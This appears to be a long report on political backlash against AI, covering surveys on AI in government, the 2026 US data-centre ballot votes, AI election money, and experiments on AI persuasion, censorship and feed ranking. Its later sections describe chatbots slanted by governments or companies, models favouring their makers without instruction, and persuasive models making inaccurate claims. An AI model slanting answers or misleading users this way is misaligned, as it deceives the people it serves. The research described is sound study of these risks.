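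The most serious practical objection is that nobody could tell a magical box from an ordinary one that was usually right. People would have to check its answers against their own judgment, which is supposedly worse than the box's, or take its makers' word for it. A good record would help, but the box might fail on a new kind of problem after officials had forgotten how to decide for themselves. The thought experiment assumes the box never makes mistakes, but the risk of mistakes is one of the main reasons to keep the power to take decisions back.

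Some legal scholars have proposed, more modestly, that algorithms could help answer populist distrust. They argue that a government earns legitimacy partly by protecting people's rights and improving their lives, so it should use algorithms to find policies that do this. Citizens would control which issues go to AI and could challenge the results. The scholars say critics should compare this arrangement with politics as it is, including populism, rather than with an ideal democracy.

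This version avoids much of the objection about control. But the right to challenge a result does little good if people cannot understand the result or if the government ignores the rulings, as Australia's did with Robodebt. This version also assumes that better results would win over people who distrust the government, although they may object to the machine itself.

### Who wants machines in place of politicians

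König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, tested whether they do. He surveyed 1,115 people from an online panel representative of Germans aged 18 to 74. They rated six uses of AI from 1 to 5, which he grouped into three pairs:

- In administration, AI would perform routine or complex tasks.
- In an advisory role, it would help to prepare political decisions or assist members of parliament.
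- In place of politicians, it would make their decisions or compete in elections.

Respondents were less supportive of roles that gave AI more authority. Only routine administration had an average score above the midpoint. Replacing politicians was very unpopular, although about 10% of respondents scored it at the midpoint or higher.

König also asked people how democracy should work. He measured support for five ideas separately, because a person can favor several of them, and compared each with support for AI, controlling for age, education, ideology and other characteristics.

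| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Link with support for replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Competing views and continual debate | Lower support |
| Populist | Politics that directly carries out the people's one true will | Lower support |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best policy | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians left to get on with governing | Higher support |
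| Majoritarian-relativist | A government that gives people whatever they currently want | Higher support |

The technocratic result is surprising because government by AI looks like an extreme form of government by experts. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. His three technocratic questions did not fit together very well, and some other ways of combining them produced a weak positive link.

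People's ideas of democracy made almost no difference to their support for using AI in administration and advice. Their general optimism about AI mattered most. König therefore expects that good experiences with commercial AI could make people more willing to accept it in government. His article appeared online in November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so few of his respondents can have used a capable chatbot. Their answers may not reflect opinion now.

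Earlier surveys by IE University in Spain seemed to find far more support. In 2021, about 45% of Germans and 65% of Spaniards approved of reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. Somebody who only wanted fewer politicians could easily say yes to that. König asked about AI making politicians' decisions, without mentioning a smaller parliament. The surveys also used different answer scales, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. A fairer test would ask each question of a different random half of the same sample.

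In the German results, political discontent had almost no connection with support for AI. People who were less satisfied with democracy were only slightly more willing to replace politicians. People with a populist idea of democracy were less willing to do so, which suggests they may be hard to win over with algorithms.

König's measure of discontent, however, was based mainly on how well politicians represent citizens and did not cover whether officials take bribes, the grievance Rama used. Someone who strongly objects to an AI prime minister might still prefer software to a corrupt official when applying for a permit or bidding for a contract. Distrust of officials can therefore lead people to accept more delegation, even if few of them were asking for it. Populist views also made little difference to support for AI in administration, so populists may not resist automation there any more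 than other people do, although that is where governments have automated most.

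## The revolt against AI in the United States, 2025–2026

König's German respondents answered hypothetical questions about AI in government, but many Americans have now voted on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, the day of the congressional midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46.

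People in the movement behind these votes worry about electricity bills, jobs, powerful companies and even human survival. They have paid much less attention to software that makes official decisions about people.

### From zoning disputes to national politics

A data centre can bring a town jobs, investment and property tax revenue. It also needs a lot of land, electricity and water, and its cooling systems and generators make noise. A company can offer an AI model to a town's residents without anyone's permission, but a developer usually needs the local council's approval to build a data centre there, which gives residents a decision they can fight.

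These fights began to affect elections in November 2025. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, named data centres as one reason Democrats won in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan, had not expected to mention data centres, but he took up the issue after developers proposed four in his district during the race and voters kept asking about them. He beat two more moderate Democrats in the primary, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong made a moratorium on data centre construction a main theme of her campaign for the Democratic nomination for governor.

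By the autumn, candidates in at least 45 states had mentioned AI on their campaign websites. Data centres made up by far the largest share of the AI policies they discussed, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

The movement also produced an unusual alliance between Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist who once advised Trump in the White House. On 15 September 2026 both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group. In March the institute had published 33 principles, including that humans must remain in charge of AI. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes the event's aim as persuading Congress to act faster.

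Both men attack elites in the name of ordinary people. But by Müller's test, a populist must claim to be the people's only true representative, which is hard to do while sharing a platform with a political opponent. The alliance was probably possible because the principles were broad. Someone who wants public ownership of AI and someone who wants to protect American workers from foreign competition can both agree that humans should stay in charge.

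### The votes on data centres

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) followed all 47 measures with an online tracker. News organizations counted 41, also with a single exception. The restrictive side won 73% of about 260,000 total votes, and most results were not close.

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted against the rezonings in November. In nearby Ashville, a similar majority rejected the village's agreement with the company EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% voted for restrictions. Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, voted about 83% to make its existing ban harder to undo.

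*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists nine Ohio communities that approved bans on data centres. Four banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and the other five banned all of them.

Lundry recorded only one defeat for the restrictive side, in Harwood, North Dakota. About three-quarters of the 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required an outside review and a public hearing before the town could approve large industrial projects. The ballot question did not mention data centres. The restrictive side averaged 64% in the nine measures that did not mention them, compared with 76% in the others. Some people who would vote against a data centre may therefore be unwilling to support general limits on industry.

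Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these towns were not a random sample of the country. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters nationally, and in every closely contested Senate race, also opposed building a data center in their community.

The protests worked quickly where residents could vote before construction. As in Boston, they stopped a plan, so nothing had to be replaced. But the vote in Ashville does not prevent EdgeConneX from building elsewhere, and it does not protect residents whose benefits depend on an algorithm.

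### The money on both sides

Most of the industry's campaign money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the argument about regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

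The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write a state AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is not evidence that voters wanted less regulation. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

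After that, the AI groups were more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million in August 2025 and finished with just over $20 million.

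Some reports give larger totals that combine spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. Their most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown had called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", but the crypto groups opposed Brown for a different reason.

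The results show that money could not reliably buy a seat. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, published the morning after the election, White found that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known winner. The evidence that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money is weaker. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by the two AI networks lost. But one of those networks, Public First, favours regulation, so voters who wanted tighter rules had no reason to reject its candidates for having its support. A general swing against Republicans probably explains many of these defeats.

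### How much AI mattered to voters

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) describes the elections as a stunning rebuke to the AI industry.

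Polls taken before the election showed widespread worry about AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, which Our World in Data cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

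But it is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned about AI, and a voter has to weigh it against every other issue. In the AP's election survey, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining three in ten were divided among all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

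Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, because a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. CBS News also reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important one. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a voter can consider several issues major and still choose the economy when a pollster allows only one answer.

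Party loyalty also limited the effect. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, which helped the party. But most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Lundry calls the election "an affordability election", in which data centres were the visible part of the cost of living. That is more convincing than treating it as a national vote on AI, although even a few voters switching sides over data centres could have mattered in a close race.

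Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. That 39% could be an opportunity for a politician, but it also means many people who voted for Democrats in November may not have expected them to control AI.

### What people object to

Electricity prices are the most familiar complaint about data centres, and Lundry thinks they were central to the vote. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, points to broader concerns. The link between people's expectations about electricity prices and their views of data centres fell by about half once the analysis also covered pollution, jobs, growth and the community's quality of life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else the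 researchers measured, though this may partly be because the phrase is vague. Someone who already dislikes data centres for any reason is likely to say that one would make the town a worse place to live.

The backlash is also aimed at the power of technology companies. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that data centres have become a proxy for anger about billionaires, inequality and low taxes on technology firms. In Texas the grievance was over a specific tax break, the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which may cost it a projected $3.3 billion. An El Paso organizer told Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) that rural voters had noticed the same politicians closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

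Concern about jobs extends far beyond towns with building sites. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who could imagine driverless lorries running on the motorway day and night. The Quinnipiac figure suggests that fear for human survival is also widespread, and this fear was prominent among the people behind the Pro-Human Assembly. But candidates said much more about data centres, which, unlike human survival, can be put to a local referendum.

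Government use of AI was a minor theme. The priorities AP-NORC reported were human control, workers, innovation, the environment, the economy and competition with China. A person who wants AI "under human control" might be thinking of a benefits office, but could equally be thinking of a model that escapes from a laboratory. The Pro-Human Assembly's principle that humans must remain in charge could also apply to official decisions, but it is too general to establish which agency decisions a person must make.

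This neglect is fairly easy to explain. A data centre is visible for miles, and residents can attend a hearing and vote against it, whereas the victims of a faulty algorithm are often scattered and unaware of each other, as they were in Australia and the Netherlands. Stopping data centres also would not have prevented Robodebt or Idaho's budget formula, because both needed only simple arithmetic.

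Jason Anastasopoulos, a scholar of public administration at the University of Georgia, expects government use of AI to cause more anger. In an interview (Gultasli, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*), he argues that automated systems handle average cases well and unusual ones badly, which he calls "automated majoritarianism". People who feel that AI has treated them unfairly could then support populists who promise to get rid of it. But on his own argument, if the system works acceptably for most people, those it harms will be a minority and will need other voters to care about them. He also warns that public pressure to shrink the bureaucracy could lead to full automation, which DOGE's supporters might have welcomed.

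### Cities that cancelled Flock cameras

The movement has come closest to a revolt against automated government in the campaign against cameras made by Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Police departments and towns mount the cameras beside roads to photograph passing vehicles. Software reads each licence plate and records features such as the make, colour or a roof rack. It checks the plate against lists of stolen cars and wanted people and alerts the police within seconds of a match. The system normally stores the records for 30 days, and officers can search them for a particular car. Departments that agree to share can search each other's records across the country.

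The police still decide whether to stop a car, but alerts from plate-reading software can largely determine whom they stop. If the software misreads a plate, armed officers may pull over the wrong driver. The search function raises a separate problem because it lets an officer trace the movements of people nobody suspects of anything.

Many objections from the left concerned who could use those searches. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's network on behalf of federal immigration officers, and that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched it for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said the woman's family had been worried about her safety. Libertarians and some conservatives objected to the government tracking drivers without a warrant. In 2024 the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, had sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras.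 People with opposing views on immigration could therefore ask the same council to cancel its contract with Flock.

Austin, Texas, let its Flock license plate camera program lapse in the summer of 2025. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock that August, after state officials found that the company had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. NPR counted at least 30 places that had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. That is a small share of the several thousand communities that use Flock, though the number may have risen since then.

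Cities could usually stop using the cameras without much difficulty. The contracts had end dates, nobody's income depended on the cameras, and the police could go back to patrols, witnesses and other video. The cities did lose a tool that police departments credit with helping them find stolen cars and missing people. They also could not take back what other agencies had already learned from their records.

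The next step depended on whether the objection was to the supplier or to the surveillance. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's licence-plate reader contract in May 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running under shorter agreements, then turned to another supplier, Axon. A city that changes suppliers may get better rules on sharing data, but it still records where its residents drive. Where councils gave up the cameras without replacing them, elected representatives did take back control of a government system.

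These cases offer some encouragement to people who hope that a revolt could restrain automated government. Drivers could see the cameras, and councils small enough to be sensitive to local anger could cancel them. Campaigners also had evidence of misuse that alarmed many people whom the police had never stopped. None of these conditions applies to a formula inside a state welfare agency.

### Will someone campaign to ban AI?

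An essay on the blog Artificial Futures predicts that the backlash will become much more radical. Its author thinks an ambitious political force will notice how many people are uneasy about AI and organize them around a simple demand to ban it.

The essay gives three reasons. First, a radical slogan is easier to communicate than a careful policy, so a promise to stop AI from taking people's jobs will beat a retraining programme. Second, many voters are ready for such a message. In a British survey, two groups that were overwhelmingly concerned about AI made up 45% of the population, while even the group most favourable to AI was divided and unlikely to campaign for it. Third, nobody has made a persuasive public case for building AI, so its defenders will struggle to answer a populist who asks why anyone is doing it. The essay also notes that the United States once banned alcohol, even though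 many people liked it.

The midterms support part of this. Outright bans on data centres averaged 78% support, while temporary moratoriums, all of them in Maine, averaged 74%. There were only a handful of each, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that voters preferred the milder demand. Data centres also had few visible defenders among the public, much as the essay predicted.

But a local ban on data centres is much narrower than a ban on AI, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may still vote for one. People may not even want a local ban. Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), an opinion article, cites a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed AI data centres in their area. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports a different poll, from July 2026, which asked 2,202 registered voters about a data centre that had to disclose its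 electricity use, pay the full cost of the infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. Under those conditions, 58% would allow it and 24% would stop it.

ARI campaigns for conditions like these, and its question described an unusually considerate developer. Voters in a real town may not believe the promises. Still, the gap between the two polls suggests that much of the opposition is conditional, which would make it hard to turn into support for abolishing AI altogether.

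The winning candidates were also more moderate than the prediction suggests. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end the tax exemption for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the state's next governor, had called for a moratorium until legislators could meet and pass restrictions. In December 2025, Sanders had already proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. No leading politician has come closer to the role the essay describes, but his proposal would also have left existing AI running.

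The essay also expected professionals to create the movement from above, but in Michigan, Lawrence took up data centres only after voters had kept raising them. Politicians may still turn the issue into something more radical before the 2028 presidential election. One midterm is too early to rule that out, since most candidates had been talking about AI for a year or less.

### Whether skilled workers have joined

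Earlier machines mainly displaced manual workers, whom populists have long tried to recruit. Because AI also threatens intellectual and highly skilled work, Anastasopoulos thinks populists could add lawyers, programmers and other professionals to their coalition. These professionals would bring money, connections and experience of dealing with government, much of what Robodebt's victims lacked.

The midterm results are compatible with this but barely test it. The published exit polls show that opposition to data centres crossed party lines, but that doesn't mean it crossed occupations. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July Politico poll in which 53% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Harris did better among graduates, so professionals may well have been overrepresented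 among the opponents. But Democrats had other reasons to oppose a technology that Trump was promoting.

The strongest results came from places such as Wilmington and Morgan County, where the dispute was about land and local services. Those votes suggest that a broad coalition can form without many professionals losing their jobs to AI. To test Anastasopoulos's claim, a pollster would have to ask people what work they do and whether they fear losing it to AI, then see whether professionals with that fear were more likely to change their vote than similar professionals without it. If so, the pollster would also need to ask what they wanted, since a lawyer who fears losing work to AI may not object to a tax office that uses it.

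## Whether AI could defuse or redirect a revolt

Opponents of data centres won almost every local vote in November 2026, and AI companies could not reliably protect the candidates they funded. But campaign advertising is a crude way to influence people. A chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one, and a social media company can change which grievances its users see. Whoever controls these tools might calm an angry public, or turn its anger on somebody else, without fixing the system that caused the anger.

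A government might use AI to defuse or redirect a revolt to protect its own software, and a company might do so to protect its products. An AI system might also slant its answers without being told to. Experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions and get them to sign petitions, and that some chatbots are less critical of their makers or of certain governments. It is still conjecture that anyone could use these abilities to stop or divert a real revolt against an automated system.

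### How well AI persuades people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with about 77,000 responses from British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. Averaged across the different versions of the conversation, their ratings moved 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

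Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so there is little evidence so far that AI will find the perfect message for each voter. However, about 16% of the claims in an average conversation were inaccurate, rising to almost 30% in the most persuasive conversations. A month after people had talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

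Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this increase remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. The effect was much larger, at least ten points, for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

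A dispute over a government algorithm is probably more like the ballot measure than the presidential race. Few people have a settled opinion about how an agency calculates debts, so the general public is easier to persuade. People who have been billed for debts they know they don't owe are harder to persuade.

By 2026 AI could persuade people better than experts could in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Much of its advantage came from writing more in less time. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words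 almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Participants were also bad at noticing when they had been misled. Their sense of whether the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

When the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. How much this matters depends on how long the revolt lasts. English ministers held out against the exam protests for four days, and Boston's superintendent for sixteen, so an effect lasting a few weeks might have saved either policy. The ministers responsible for Robodebt would have had to keep persuading people for years.

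A revolt also needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing one of eight real petitions. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

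This is a problem for the idea that AI will mainly pacify people, because protest organizers need to mobilize sympathizers. None of these experiments tested whether AI could talk angry people out of protesting, so they offer little evidence about how well a government could do that.

### From a paid conversation to an election

The researchers paid people to take part, and the conversations in the contest with debaters typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing a tax office's software with a minister's chatbot. Outside an experiment, people can close the chat, and they hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. Nature Asia (2025) adds that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear whether this made the AI more or less persuasive, since people who did not know might be less guarded but also less attentive.

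*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Its simulations suggested that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The paper still concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because it was hard to expose large numbers of voters to them.

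A simple example shows how much reach matters. Suppose that 100,000 people vote on whether to keep an automated system and that 20% of them are persuadable. The government gets a tenth of the persuadable voters to talk to its chatbot, which raises support for the system among them by two percentage points. The number of votes it gains is:

100,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 40

Each of these voters also takes a vote away from the other side, so the margin changes by 80 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. A fairly ordinary margin of five points would be 5,000 votes. Even if the chatbot reached every persuadable voter, the margin would change by only 800 votes. In the American data centre votes, the restrictive side led by 46 points overall.

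The example may overstate the chatbot's effect on votes, because a person who moves two points on a scale of support may not change their vote. It could also understate the effect, because a chatbot that people already consult every day could reach far more people than a campaign can, and could return to the subject many times. Researchers have not yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

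A protest can also depend on far fewer people than an election. Just over 80 people signed up to complain at the meeting where Boston parents confronted school officials. Somebody could prevent such a meeting by discouraging or obstructing a few dozen organizers, without changing public opinion.

### AI in political advertising

The most visible political use of AI in 2026 was in advertisements. Campaigns in the US midterms spent an estimated $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 such ads by early September, backed by just under $80 million, and warned that this was an undercount. Some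 of the ads fabricated a politician's words, while others only used AI in place of stock footage.

These totals measure how much campaigns paid to show the ads, not whether the ads changed anyone's mind. Nieman Lab reported that about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, and the Wesleyan Media Project also found that most were pro-Republican. Yet the Republicans lost control of Congress, and there is little reason to assume they would have lost by more without the ads. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that AI-made ads can backfire on the candidate.

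An ad also lacks a chatbot's main advantage, the ability to reply. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. In April 2026, a Republican strategist told Axios that AI agents would eventually call voters to persuade them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

### Governments and the models they influence

The clearest evidence of political control over chatbots comes from China, where the law requires AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download. They gave each model several versions of the same political request that differed only in the place concerned. The Chinese models were substantially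 more likely to refuse when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country.

The researchers also varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped people to act together. Chinese models refused more often when the request involved collective action, even if the plan was a peaceful gathering in support of the government. Earlier research had found that China's internet censors had the same priority. They left up a good deal of harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some requests that only criticized the government.

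Restrictions like these could hinder a revolt without changing anyone's mind, by denying people help with writing a leaflet or planning a march, though a determined organizer can write a leaflet without AI. Liu and colleagues point out that a refusal is harder to detect than a deleted post, because only the person who made the request sees it. But they cannot tell whether the law, the training data or the companies' own choices produced the pattern, and they did not test whether the refusals prevented any protests.

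Other governments appear to want similar control. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites reports that Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have tried to develop models that follow the government's political line.

A government may even benefit when a foreign company's chatbot refuses requests. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. In the study, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, would write a pamphlet criticizing Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticizing the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China. People under the strictest governments may therefore get the least help in criticizing them.

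There is much less evidence that elected governments have used AI to calm their own citizens. Australian ministers discredited Robodebt's victims through ordinary media briefings. But governments will have more opportunity to use AI this way as agencies put chatbots on their websites. Someone who receives a puzzling demand for money may first ask the agency's chatbot about it, and a minister could have the chatbot explain how to pay but not how to appeal. Robodebt's managers did something similar when they left the compliance division's telephone number off their letters. Kulveit and colleagues make the more alarming suggestion that a state might predict unrest and suppress it in advance, but this remains speculative.

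### Companies and what their users see

Social media companies can influence a revolt by choosing which posts people see. The best evidence that this changes political opinions comes from a study of X. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

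People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not change. Switching the algorithm off for other users had no comparable effect, probably because they kept following the activists they had found through it.

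Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to redirecting a revolt. A feed that makes people think more about crime and less about a faulty benefits system could protect the system without defending it. But the experiment does not show that X intended the change, and none of the participants were taking part in a protest at the time.

That study also compared two existing feeds, so it did not test what would happen if somebody rearranged one for a purpose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this during and after the 2024 US presidential election. It used a browser extension to randomly assign 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. The alternatives used AI to find and promote content such as constructive posts, reliable news, or material that appealed to both parties.

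On average, the new feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small amount. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers found no effect on how much people knew about the news or on their support for political violence. They could not change the feeds on people's phones, and they expect the platforms could achieve more.

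*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that was shorter but more narrowly targeted. The researchers moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After a week, seeing fewer of these posts had warmed people's feelings toward the other party by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more had cooled them by 2.5. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a company could probably make such a change without most users realizing.

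Reducing hostility between parties might not help a government under attack. Such hostility is different from anger at officials, and reducing it might strengthen a revolt. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had to put it aside to campaign together on AI. A government that wanted to break up such an alliance would do better to promote posts hostile to the other party.

Companies can also change their chatbots directly. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites an admission by xAI's head of engineering that somebody had altered the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. The change was meant to exclude sources saying that Trump or the company's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. This is good evidence that a company can slant a chatbot quickly and that outsiders may find out.

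### AI systems that act without instructions

A chatbot might favour its maker, or AI in general, even if nobody at the company asked it to. Finke and Casper tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 news stories that were embarrassing to one of the companies. They asked about each story in 25 ways and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own makers than about other companies, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not.

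The bias toward a model's own maker was strongest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always excusing the maker and always condemning everyone else. A bias of this size would be nearly impossible to spot in a single conversation, but a popular model repeats it in millions. In one of the more extreme answers, DeepSeek's model was asked whether DeepSeek should be regulated more because OpenAI had accused it of improperly taking OpenAI's data. The model said no and warned against "competitive panic".

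Finke and Casper do not know what caused the models' loyalty. The companies may have trained it into them deliberately or by accident, or the models may have developed it in some other way. The models would be acting without instruction only in the last two cases.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own companies' products about 0.2 places higher than the products' performance justified. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, had models judge a social media post about whether today's kind of AI would lead to human-level intelligence. Two OpenAI models were no more optimistic when the post mentioned OpenAI, and Google's Gemini was slightly less optimistic when the post mentioned Google.

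None of this is evidence that AI systems are trying to protect themselves from a popular revolt. A model could mildly favour its maker and still answer honestly about a government's exam algorithm. The risk of a biased answer is greater if the maker also supplies the government's software, because its model would then be answering the public's questions about a system the company runs.

### AI on the side of protesters and claimants

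Hostility to AI has risen along with chatbot use. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, yet WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported increasing discomfort with AI's effects on jobs, energy bills and society, and by September most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. This is only weak evidence that chatbots aren't quietly winning people over to AI, because hostility might have grown even faster without them. But it suggests that higher electricity bills or the fear of losing a job easily outweigh any influence chatbots have in AI's favour.

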